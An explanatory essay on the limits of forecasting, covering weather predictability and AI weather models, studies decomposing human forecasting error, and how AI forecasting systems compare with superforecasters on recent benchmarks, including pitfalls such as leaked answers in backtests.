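Researchers estimate the limit by running a weather model twice from almost identical starting states and seeing how long the two runs stay alike. Zhang, Emanuel and colleagues (2019) did this with two global models in *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* Zhang's university, Penn State, reported a limit of about two weeks on average. Reliable forecasts already reached nine or ten days, which left four or five to gain. If forecasts gained a day per decade, they would reach the limit in the 2060s.

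Two other researchers, Žagar and Szunyogh, questioned the method. The *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) describes the extra five days as the best case, which would need a nearly perfect model and a starting error one-tenth the size of today's.

In *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) ran a physics-based model from ten levels of starting error, from today's level down to a thousandth of it. The forecast horizon lengthened steadily until the error had fallen to about a tenth of today's, as it would under ordinary chaos. Below that, each reduction added less time, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact figure depends on how much error a user can tolerate.

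Today's forecasters can therefore still get the full benefit of better measurements. Durran and Gingrich (2014) similarly suggest that errors in the large patterns, rather than disturbances as small as a butterfly's, may often limit forecasts of regional weather.

The limit also depends on the kind of weather being forecast. Bauer and colleagues put it at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for dangerous weather, about a month for large patterns and about a season for unusual conditions in the global circulation. Forecasters can already predict the Pacific warming and cooling known as El Niño three or four months ahead, because the ocean changes slowly.

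### What AI weather models changed

Since about 2023, AI models have matched or beaten the best physics-based models on most of the usual measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. A neural network is trained on about forty years of past weather, without being given the physical equations, to predict the next 6 to 24 hours from the current state. Its predictions are then fed back in to forecast further ahead. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, note that by one earlier estimate this kind of forecasting would need 10³⁰ years of data. They also note that the models do badly on extremes that are unprecedented in their training data.

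So far, AI weather models have done more to reduce the computing a forecast needs than to extend how far ahead it is reliable. Pangu-Weather, one of the first of these models, stayed above the 60% mark for 9.3 days in its developers' tests. That is about as far ahead as reliable forecasts already reached in 2019, according to Penn State.

The models also seem to lack the butterfly effect. In *Can Artificial Intelligence‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Selz and Craig gave Pangu-Weather starting errors a thousand times smaller than today's. Such errors grow rapidly within hours in a physics-based model, but in Pangu-Weather they grew slowly, as if the atmosphere had no limit on its predictability. Selz and Craig tested six AI models in a 2026 study, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Rounding errors and other numerical noise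 gave some of the models an apparent limit of 15 to 17 days, and some of that noise vanished on a different type of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2026) reports that four recent probabilistic models also miss the fast early growth of errors.

This does no known harm to daily forecasts, whose starting errors are far too large for the effect to matter. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that it helps. The training data leave out small, fast processes, so a model learns their average effect on the large patterns without picking up their errors. Pangu-Weather comes in four versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 1-hour version responded to tiny errors more as real physics would, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version.

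That comparison isn't conclusive by itself, because a model that takes 24 times as many steps has 24 times as many chances to add its own errors. But the same pattern appeared in a toy model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on every variable at every time step forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than networks trained on only the slow ones at wider intervals.

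### Thirty days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge the two-week limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They ran GraphCast, another AI model, from 732 starting times in 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this hundreds of times. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere.

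At ten days, the average error fell by 86%, and each of the 732 forecasts improved by at least 77%. For 61 of the starting times, the starting state was fitted to 32 days of weather. These forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and kept some statistically detectable skill for 33. The earlier estimates of the limit cited in the study are 17 days for the middle latitudes, more than 20 for the tropics and about 23 for averages of many runs.

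Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the following month's weather. The 27.5 days of useful skill fall within the 32 days of weather that the procedure used. An election analyst could do something similar after the vote by adjusting thousands of poll answers, each within its margin of error, until her model gave the exact result. This would show that some set of answers leads to the right result, but she could not have known which set before the vote.

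The corrections also changed quickly from day to day, so forecasters can't learn them once and reuse them. Adding the average correction to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%. Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to find the best starting states in real time.

Their claim is about what the atmosphere allows. They argue that if small errors destroyed all skill at predicting large-scale weather within two weeks, no starting state should have matched the real weather for a month. They think small-scale errors may have only a weak influence on the large patterns. They also doubt that the procedure merely exploits quirks of the network, because the starting state contains only 1.6% as many numbers as the month of weather it has to reproduce. In addition, the average corrections form a physically sensible pattern, a stronger circulation in the tropics.

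GraphCast lacks the fast error growth in dispute, so it may be much easier to steer than the real atmosphere. The corrections to the starting states also seem to compensate partly for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same corrected starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, though Pangu-Weather could use only some of the corrections. Selz and Craig considered this work in 2026 and still trust physics-based models more on this question.

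Vonich and Hakim suggest testing the corrected starting states in a physics-based model, which would help. Lorenz described a more demanding test in 1972. He said that a method that generally gave good daily forecasts two weeks or more ahead would prove conclusively that such forecasts are possible, whatever the theory implied. By that standard, about two weeks is still the best estimate of the limit for day-to-day weather, though it is less certain than before these experiments.

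### Why climate is different

Scientists can project the climate of 2060, even though nobody can forecast the weather on 15 July next year, because climate projections describe typical conditions rather than the weather on a particular day. Lorenz showed that, with imperfect measurements, forecasts of a system like the atmosphere get worse until only its regular cycles remain predictable. The seasons are one such cycle, so anyone can say that London will be warmer in July 2060 than in January 2060.

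The long-run record of July temperatures is a base rate, and a climate projection forecasts how that base rate will change. The projection depends very little on today's weather and mostly on outside conditions that change slowly and affect every year, such as how much heat the atmosphere traps.

Suppose a city's July temperatures vary by about 4°C from day to day, and its July average varies by 1.5°C from year to year. If the climate warms by 1.5°C, nobody could detect the change from a single day. But if the years vary independently, a thirty-year average varies by only 1.5/√30, or about 0.3°C, so the warming would be about five times as large as that variation.

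Climate projections are also conditional. They estimate the warming that would follow from a certain amount of greenhouse gas, without predicting how much people will emit. Popper accepted predictions of this kind. In practice, emissions may be harder to predict than the warming they cause.

Averaging and slowly changing conditions also help at shorter ranges. Lorenz suggested in 1972 that a week's average temperature might be predictable further ahead than the daily pattern. Leung and colleagues attribute most of the forecast skill found beyond two weeks to averaging over time and to the slowly changing parts of the climate system.

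### From the atmosphere to human affairs

Bauer and colleagues consider daily feedback on forecasts a fundamental advantage of their field. In forty years, a person making seven-day forecasts can collect about 2,000 results that don't overlap, while a person making 25-year forecasts can collect one. Political forecasters could also score forecasts of the same quantities repeatedly. They would learn quickly from forecasts made weeks or months ahead, but they would have to wait decades to score those made decades ahead.

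Meteorologists also started with equations for how air moves and heats up, which nobody has for a society. The AI models show that a forecaster can learn from past data instead, but their training data came from physics-based models combined with a vast number of observations, and air followed the same physical laws in 1980 as it does today. An AI weather model can also learn about a storm in one region from similar storms elsewhere. Political forecasters similarly learn about one country from others, but there are only about two hundred countries, and they change their institutions and copy one another.

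The two-week limit comes from how quickly errors grow in moving air, so we can't use it to infer how far ahead political events can be forecast. Meteorologists found it by simulating the same atmosphere twice with a tiny difference, and they traced the bad forecast of 2014 to the Pacific in a similar way. Nobody can rerun the summer of 1914 with one detail changed, so it is much harder to learn how far ahead anyone could have seen the war coming, or which missing facts mattered.

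Lorenz's reasoning might still apply in outline. A rumour can cross a city in hours, while a change in public opinion may take months and a new constitution decades. If fast, small events regularly redirect slow, large ones, then each refinement of the data about individuals would extend the forecast horizon by less than the one before. But if institutions absorb most small events, as the thermostats in the previous section absorbed differences in temperature, a forecaster of large events would need little of that data. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth, and the answer probably differs between a central bank and a street protest.

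In human affairs, the closest counterpart to a climate projection would be a forecast of how a base rate will shift, such as how often cities will default on their pensions as their populations age. Climate scientists can make projections for conditions nobody has recorded because the physics still applies, but a forecaster of societies has to assume that people will respond to new conditions roughly as they did to old ones.

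## How much of the lost accuracy is human error?

A month before an event, avoidable mistakes in judgment seem to account for between a quarter and a half of people's forecasting error. That estimate comes from a statistical model of the Good Judgment Project's data. No comparable estimate exists for forecasts five or ten years ahead, and most studies that seem to show a ceiling on accuracy covered forecasts only days or months ahead.

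### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) explains a forecaster's accuracy with three factors. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Noise is variation in her forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. Information is how much of the relevant evidence her forecasts reflect, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is omniscience.

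They illustrate this with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the chance of two heads. The table adds the Brier score each forecaster could expect.

| Forecaster | Her forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | 25% | 0.19 |
| Also sees the first toss (information) | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Sees nothing, and thinks heads has a 60% chance (bias) | 36% | 0.20 |
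| Sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first (noise) | 0% or 50% | 0.25 |

The forecaster who sees the first toss and the one who sees an unrelated toss vary their answers by the same amount. The first forecaster's score improves because her answers vary with the outcome, while the second would have scored better by saying 25% every time.

For real events, the model uses a hidden total, Z*, of all the evidence for and against the event, including evidence that doesn't exist yet. The event happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster forms her own total, Z, from what she has seen and turns it into a probability. Then

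bias = average of Z − average of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

where covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together.

Measuring any of these takes many forecasts on many questions. If people's average forecast is above the frequency of the events, they are biased upwards. If their forecasts are higher for events that happen than for events that don't, they have information. Scatter unrelated to the outcomes is noise. The method also has to assume that people don't know how biased and noisy they are, because a forecaster who knew would have corrected her answers, and her forecasts would then look like those of someone with less information.

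Satopää and colleagues applied the model to yes/no questions that were open for at most 180 days, with "yes" always meaning a change from the status quo. Their main results use forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. On 140 questions, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for ordinary teams trained in probability. In the model, about 51% of this advantage came from less noise, 30% from less bias and 19% from more information. For their advantage over untrained people working alone, the split was 50%, 32% and 17%.

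The large share for noise was a surprise because the project's earlier publications emphasised superforecasters' ability to pick up subtle clues. It is also the most certain part of the result. The estimated probability that superforecasters were less noisy than the trained teams was almost 1, compared with only 0.73 that they were less biased. Even the project's training for individuals, which was meant to reduce biases, worked almost entirely by reducing noise.

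The exact shares depend partly on a convention about the order in which errors are removed. Suppose a forecaster with no information answers 0% or 100% at random about events that happen half the time, for a score of 0.5. Removing her noise first would improve the score to 0.25, and giving her perfect information would then improve it to 0. But if she got the information first, noise would still make her answers random, and her score would stay at 0.5 until the noise was removed too. Satopää and colleagues average over all possible orders, which in this example attributes 0.375 of the 0.5-point improvement to removing noise and 0.125 to adding information.

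### How much could be corrected

Those shares explain the gap between two groups of people, but even the better group may be far from making the best use of what it knows. The paper gives a formula for the expected score, so we can enter each group's estimates and then set bias and noise to zero. The middle column of the table shows an easier correction, in which someone who knows a group's record adjusts each of its forecasts for the group's usual bias and noise, mostly by moving the forecast towards the base rate.

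| Group | Expected score in the model | Each forecast adjusted | No bias or noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Trained teams | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Superforecasters | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Removing bias and noise would cut the untrained individuals' score by nearly half and the superforecasters' by just under a quarter. These proportions are rough, because the model reproduces the differences between the three groups' scores fairly well but makes the scores themselves too high. The actual scores were 0.19, 0.14 and 0.08.

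The last column contains only the error from missing information. Some of that information existed but the forecasters overlooked it or never gathered it, and the rest didn't exist yet. The model combines both in one number, so bias and noise give a minimum for human error, and these estimates don't show how much higher the true figure is.

They also explain little about why accuracy falls with time. Satopää and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the last 60 days before the questions resolved, and found that the superforecasters' lead was larger further out. At 60 days, they led mainly because their forecasts had less noise and bias, and information contributed more to their lead as the date approached. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found that confidence and accuracy rose together as news came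 in, with overconfidence of only about 3%. Over these few months, forecasts made further ahead seem to have been worse mainly because people had less information, though some of the information they lacked may have been available at the time.

### What a machine could remove

Noise is the easiest part to remove, because random errors tend to cancel out in an average of many forecasts. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simply averaging people's forecasts improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and extracted more information.

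A machine can learn from past results to correct a bias, as long as the bias stays the same. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained a language model on 7,076 news questions with known answers and tested it on 965 others, with horizons of 7 to 90 days. Training it with the Brier score as the reward improved its Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. They estimate that reduced bias lowered the expected score by 5.8%, better information by 3.7% and reduced noise by only 0.4%. Without training, taking the median of five answers instead of a single answer improved the score to 0.179.

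The language model saw the same articles before and after training, so its gain in information must have come from making better use of them. A machine can therefore supply some missing information without new evidence. It could also read more than any person has time for. But it can't use evidence in a private archive until someone opens the archive, and no forecaster can use evidence that doesn't exist yet.

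Machines can also have human-like faults that appear only at longer horizons. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) describes tests in which language models forecast a series of numbers that tends to return to its average after random shocks. Suppose half of any gap from the average remains after each step. If the series is now 8 above its average, the best forecast is 4 above for the next step and 0.25 above for the fifth. The researchers know the rule, so they can separate a model's mistakes from the shocks. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, were close to the best forecast one step ahead but showed human-like biases at later steps.

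### When better methods barely help

Another way to look for a limit is to see whether a great deal more effort or data improves the forecasts. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, compared betting markets with very simple models. For American football, the model needed only how often home teams win and each team's share of wins over its last 16 games:

chance of a home win = 0.58 + (home team's share − visitors' share) / 2

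A model based on home advantage and the teams' win records gives a home team that has won 75% of its games a 70.5% chance of beating visitors who have won half of theirs. The markets' predictions of the final points margin had a typical error of 13.3 points, compared with 13.7 for this model and 14.5 for a model that used only home advantage. In 19,633 baseball games, the market and the equivalent model had the same typical error to two decimal places. For the opening takings of 97 films, the market's price on the day before release was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.9, compared with about 2.0 for a model based on the number of screens and web searches.

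Goel and colleagues report that the markets were 3% more accurate than the model on football margins and 6% more accurate on films. The 3% figure understates the markets' advantage in skill, because the markets removed about 16% of the squared error of a forecast based only on home advantage, while the model removed about 11%.

Sports leagues try to keep games close, which could hide the value of better forecasting. Goel and colleagues therefore repeated the football test on games between teams with winning records and teams with losing records, and the Las Vegas market's lead was still only 0.3 points. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* objects that sports are unusually hard to predict, since geopolitical forecasters beat the base rate by more than sports markets do.

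Social scientists had trouble beating simple methods too. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), 86 teams received 39 months of data on twelve American trends, including life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias, and predicted each month from May 2020 to April 2021. The teams beat the historical average, a random walk and a straight-line extrapolation on only one of the twelve trends. On average they were no more accurate than 802 members of the public, though they did better on four trends.

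Six months into the period, 120 teams made new or updated forecasts using the latest data, and they beat all three methods on five trends. Beating all three is a demanding test, because nobody could have known in advance which would do best on a given trend. The forecasts also covered the first year of the pandemic, and nearly all the data came from before it. Even so, the most accurate teams tended to use simpler models and to base their predictions on past data. Teams with expertise in the subject also did better.

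Neither study rules out that much better data would help. Martin and colleagues had far more data when they predicted how many times people would share a post on Twitter. They used 852 million posts by 51 million users from February 2015, and predicted each post's total using only information available before anyone shared it. Their best model explained 42% of the variation, or 48% for posts with complete data, compared with about 34% in an earlier study. The content of a post explained less than 5%. How widely people had shared the user's earlier posts predicted the total almost as well as all the information combined.

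The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, tested predictions much further ahead. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for families in a long-running American survey, such as eviction and a parent losing a job. To predict children's school grades at age 15, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child's life up to age nine, and the grades of 2,121 children to learn from. When the organisers tested the predictions on other children, the best explained 19% of the variation in grades. The other five outcomes were also hard to predict.

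| Outcome | How far ahead | Variation explained by a simple method | By the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football margin | Days | 11% | 16% |
| Film's opening takings | 1 day | 87% | 88% |
| Shares of a post | Up to about two months | Almost as much as the best | 42–48% |
| School grades | 6 years | – | 19% |

The apparent limit on forecast accuracy varies widely, and it depends on more than how far ahead the event is. A football game a few days away is about as hard to predict as a child's grades six years ahead.

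### Why the grades were hard to predict

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children's grades had been much better or worse than predicted. They kept the predicted and actual grades from the main interviewer to avoid steering the conversation.

Lundberg and colleagues split the prediction error into irreducible error and learning error. Even if many children had identical survey records, their grades would differ, and no method that uses only those records could predict which child would do better. This spread is the irreducible error. Learning error is the gap between the predicted grade and the true average for such children. The two add up to the expected squared error.

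Their "irreducible" error includes more than irreducible uncertainty, because a better survey could reduce it. The interviews suggested three sources of this error, and only one of them could not have been measured by the time the survey ended at age nine.

- Some events happened afterwards. One girl's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and the girl began to struggle at school. A boy whose predicted average was 3.15 out of 4 got 1.75, after a term of online schooling in the basement, where he often played video games.
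- The survey left some things out. One girl with a difficult home life had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school every morning, and her grades were well above the prediction.
- Some answers were too coarse. A girl could say only that she was "not very close" to her mother, when in fact the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

These stories don't show how much each source contributed, and explaining a bad grade afterwards is easier than predicting it. Another child whose father died might have done well at school. Lundberg and colleagues also found no short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

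Learning error could also have been large. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 pieces of information to 1,000, a simple model that allowed them to interact in pairs would have 500,500 numbers to estimate from data on 2,121 children. Studying more children would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. Asking more questions could reduce the irreducible error but make learning harder.

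### Does equal failure prove a limit?

All 160 teams did badly, but they all had the same survey, so a forecaster with other evidence might still do better. Suppose a hundred teams use only published budgets to predict which of the federation's provinces will default, but the defaults depend on secret loans. All hundred would fail about equally, and a forecaster who had seen the loan contracts would easily beat them. The teams' failures would suggest that the budgets contain little more of use, but wouldn't show whether other evidence could help.

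Even the conclusion about the budgets could be wrong, because the teams might all have had too few past cases to learn from. Yan and Rahal also warn that new kinds of data can make it possible to predict outcomes once judged unpredictable, as happened when satellites improved weather forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere.

Martin and colleagues accept that new data or methods might beat their best model, so they looked for a limit on accuracy in a simulated social network of 7 million users, where posts spread from person to person by chance. In a simulation, researchers can release the same post from the same user many times. The average result is the best possible prediction, and the variation around it is luck. A forecaster with perfect knowledge could in theory do much better than their real model, but only if posts were all of similar quality. Modest differences in quality, or small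 errors in judging it, lowered the limit a lot. They conclude that the realistic limit is probably close to the accuracy they had already achieved.

This is a better argument than equal failure, but it gives the limit for the simulated network. The real limit could be higher or lower, depending on whether sharing on Twitter is more or less regular than the simulation assumed. The limit also applies only to predictions made before a post begins to spread. Forecasters who can watch the first shares do much better, because early success tends to bring more success.

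A better forecast made from information that was obtainable at the time proves that some of the earlier error was avoidable. Statistical models beat Tetlock's experts, for example, so some of the experts' error in political forecasting was avoidable. But repeated failures to improve on a forecast can't prove that the remaining error was unavoidable.

### Separating the causes at five or ten years

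None of these studies measured how the two causes change over several years. The forecasts of social trends stopped at twelve months. The Fragile Families Challenge tested only one gap, of six years, so it can't show whether predictions from age 12 would have been much better than those from age 9.

Researchers could separate the causes by asking forecasters about the same events at different times, such as one, five and ten years ahead, and keeping a sealed archive of what the forecasters could have read at each date. Other forecasters who didn't know the outcomes could later work from the same archive. Some of them could also get records that were obtainable at the time but that nobody had collected. The scores might look like these invented ones.

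| Forecasters | 1 year ahead | 10 years ahead | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists at the time | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Best forecaster with the same archive | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Best forecaster with the extra records | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The specialists' accuracy fell by 0.10 between one-year and ten-year forecasts. Of that loss, 0.01 would come from using the archive less well at ten years, and 0.02 from records that nobody collected. The other 0.07 might be irreducible, but a better forecaster could still change that estimate.

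The study would also need many questions, with several independent forecasts of each to measure noise. Satopää and colleagues used between 87 and 191 questions in each comparison, and those questions were only weakly related. Ten-year questions are more likely to be related, because one war or recession could decide dozens of them. The study would therefore need to start groups of questions in several different years. If it started one group each year for ten years, beginning in 2027, it would finish in 2046.

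Researchers could save time by giving old archives to a language model trained only on text from before the forecast date. They would have to take the questions from lists written at the time, because anyone writing them now would know which subjects turned out to matter. Simulated worlds could provide a further check. Satopää and colleagues ran a small pilot in which people predicted the moves of computer players in a repeated game, and the researchers deliberately added bias, noise or extra information. Their model correctly identified which of the three they had added. Researchers can also rerun a game like this and calculate the true odds.

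## How good are AI forecasters, and at what horizons have they been tested?

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that mostly resolved within days or months. Almost nothing is known about their accuracy several years ahead, because the systems are too new for such forecasts to have resolved.

### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model inside a program that leads it through a research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) writes that using one feels much like using any other AI, but is slower and more expensive because it does more work.

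Metaculus runs dozens of simple forecasting bots to compare language models with one another. Each bot searches the internet for news about the question and gives the results to the model with about thirty lines of instructions. The model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes. The instructions also include the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. The bot does this five times and submits a combined forecast.

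More elaborate systems first split the question into parts. To forecast whether a government will fall by June, for example, a system might separately research the size of its majority, the date of the next budget vote and how often similar coalitions have collapsed. One of the most accurate of these systems, built by the company Cassi AI, writes sub-questions and search queries, discards old or irrelevant articles, and has several models make forecasts. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces a final probability.

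These programs matter more than they used to. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus's best simple bot came second out of 96 in its bot tournament. In spring 2026, the best one came 18th out of 173. More reasoning also helps. Metaculus ran standard and longer-reasoning versions of eight models, and the longer-reasoning version scored better in all eight cases. The choice of search engine made no clear difference.

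### Level with the best people

The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions", which are taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One example is whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

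In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

The human forecasts in this comparison all date from 21 July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered the questions once, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis posted on a forum. The AI systems answered different questions later, so the Institute has to adjust for how hard each set was. For market questions, it measures difficulty by the market's own error. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.017 better than the market's, and Cassi's was 0.022 better. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, Cassi's margin was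 harder to achieve than the superforecasters'.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

In other contests, AI competes against people answering at the same time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, for the first time, and that another AI came second. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He had changed his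 mind by the time he wrote *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), about a month before the win, which noted that bots held five of the top ten places.

Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison called FutureEval. A team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their track records on the site, answers the same questions as the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. The professionals get three days for each question, and the bots can't see their forecasts.

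When the answer to a yes/no question turns out to be "yes", the score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), so a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table converts the average score into the probability that the bots would have assigned to the right answer on a typical question if the professionals had assigned it 50%.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability when the professionals gave 50% |
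|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 45% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 46% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 42% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calls the latest gap between the professionals and the bots far too small to be statistically significant, though that doesn't prove the teams are equal. In spring, with 99 questions, the margin of error ran from a professional lead of about 5 points to a bot lead of about 2.

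Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer. Combining forecasts therefore seems to help bots more than it helps professionals. This may be because the bots worked separately, while the professionals could read one another's forecasts and comments before answering, so each of their forecasts already drew on the whole group. Adding weaker bots lowered the team's score, though, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

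### How far ahead the tests look

All of these contests are short. The spring FutureEval questions opened between 7 January and 15 April 2026 and settled by the end of May, so every forecast covered less than five months. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and what petrol would cost in April. Metaculus found that the bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on the other types, though the samples were small. It did not break the results down by horizon.

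ForecastBench has been running since 2024 and could eventually test longer forecasts, but its leading systems are recent. Cassi's top entry dates from 10 May 2026, so when the Institute announced parity in mid-July, none of that entry's forecasts could have been scored at a horizon longer than about ten weeks. The superforecasters had given their answers two years earlier, so some of their market questions may have taken much longer to settle. Adjusting for question difficulty doesn't fully correct for this difference if a forecaster's lead over the market depends on the horizon.

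*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) found that the lead depends on the horizon. It tested 23 language models on Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on questions from the betting exchange Kalshi. The models forecast 1,367 events, 76% of them in sport, and all got the same news articles and current market prices. Each model made a first forecast, another halfway between then and the market's close, another halfway through the remaining time, and so on.

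Several models beat the market when they forecast far ahead of settlement, but the market beat them in the last hours. The group of forecasts made closest to settlement covers the last three hours, and Yang and colleagues' example of a long lead is a week, not years.

Yang and colleagues suggest that models are good at combining general knowledge when there is little news, while traders react faster to late news. A simpler reason may be that the models usually gave less extreme probabilities than the market did, which also improves the score if early prices are overconfident but worsens it once the result is nearly certain. Over the whole period, the models and the market scored similarly. GPT-5, the best of the five models the paper highlights, scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference within the margin of error.

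*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) tested models on questions drawn from news articles and grouped the questions by the month they settled, from May to August 2025. Accuracy and Brier scores got gradually worse from month to month, as expected, but each month had different questions, and the later months had fewer.

None of this shows how an AI forecaster's accuracy changes between one year and five. *Expert Political Judgment* has no counterpart for AI yet.

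### Copied prices

A high score can also be misleading at short horizons. For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Anyone could get a respectable score by copying that price. Dominus calculated what that score would be on ForecastBench's index, where higher is better and always forecasting 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
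|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own simple models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Without the price, the simple models were hardly better than a constant forecast of 50%, and even when they were shown the price, they would have done better if they had just repeated it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the price they had been shown.

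Only Cassi and the superforecasters stood out on the other side. Either lead would look convincing alone, but luck could produce about two such results among so many entries. Dominus still takes them seriously because other people had singled out both before the analysis. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

On market questions, parity means that Cassi's system and the superforecasters improved on the market price by similar small amounts. This matters for long-range forecasting, where there is often no market price to start from.

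Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test that supports the same conclusion. An AI system forecast the US central bank's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, market prices implied a chance of a cut in the low 90s in percentage terms, and the AI's forecast was at one point below 90%. Superforecasters put the chance at 100%, and the bank cut rates. One decision is weak evidence, but it illustrates that a forecaster can beat a market only by disagreeing with it and being right.

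Trading profits would be better evidence, because a forecaster can't make money just by agreeing with the market price. The founder of a forecasting company told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Founders are less likely to mention large losses, so this result may not be typical. In Prophet Arena, a trader who bet a dollar on every question according to GPT-5's forecasts would have got back 94 cents per bet on average.

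### Leaked answers and selected questions

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so developers often test their systems on past events, which is called backtesting. For example, they might tell the model to assume it is March 2024 and ask about April. The results are unreliable if the model has access to the outcomes.

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. They distinguish answers leaked through the documents a system retrieves from answers the model may have learned in training. They conclude that measurement is one of the field's central limitations.

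Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show that limiting a search to old pages doesn't reliably keep out later information. They searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the pandemic began. The pages may have been old, but the search engine's ranking reflected later events. Some pages also carry the wrong date. One dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October.

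A test question can reveal its own answer. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the tester already has an answer in 2025, it must be no. A model that knows the date of the test can work this out. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test, and at least 10% in another, were easy for reasons like this.

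Questions that people write from news reports after the event can also give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues quote one that asks whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that in October. In one set of such questions, even weak programs got more than 80% right by picking up on how the questions were written.

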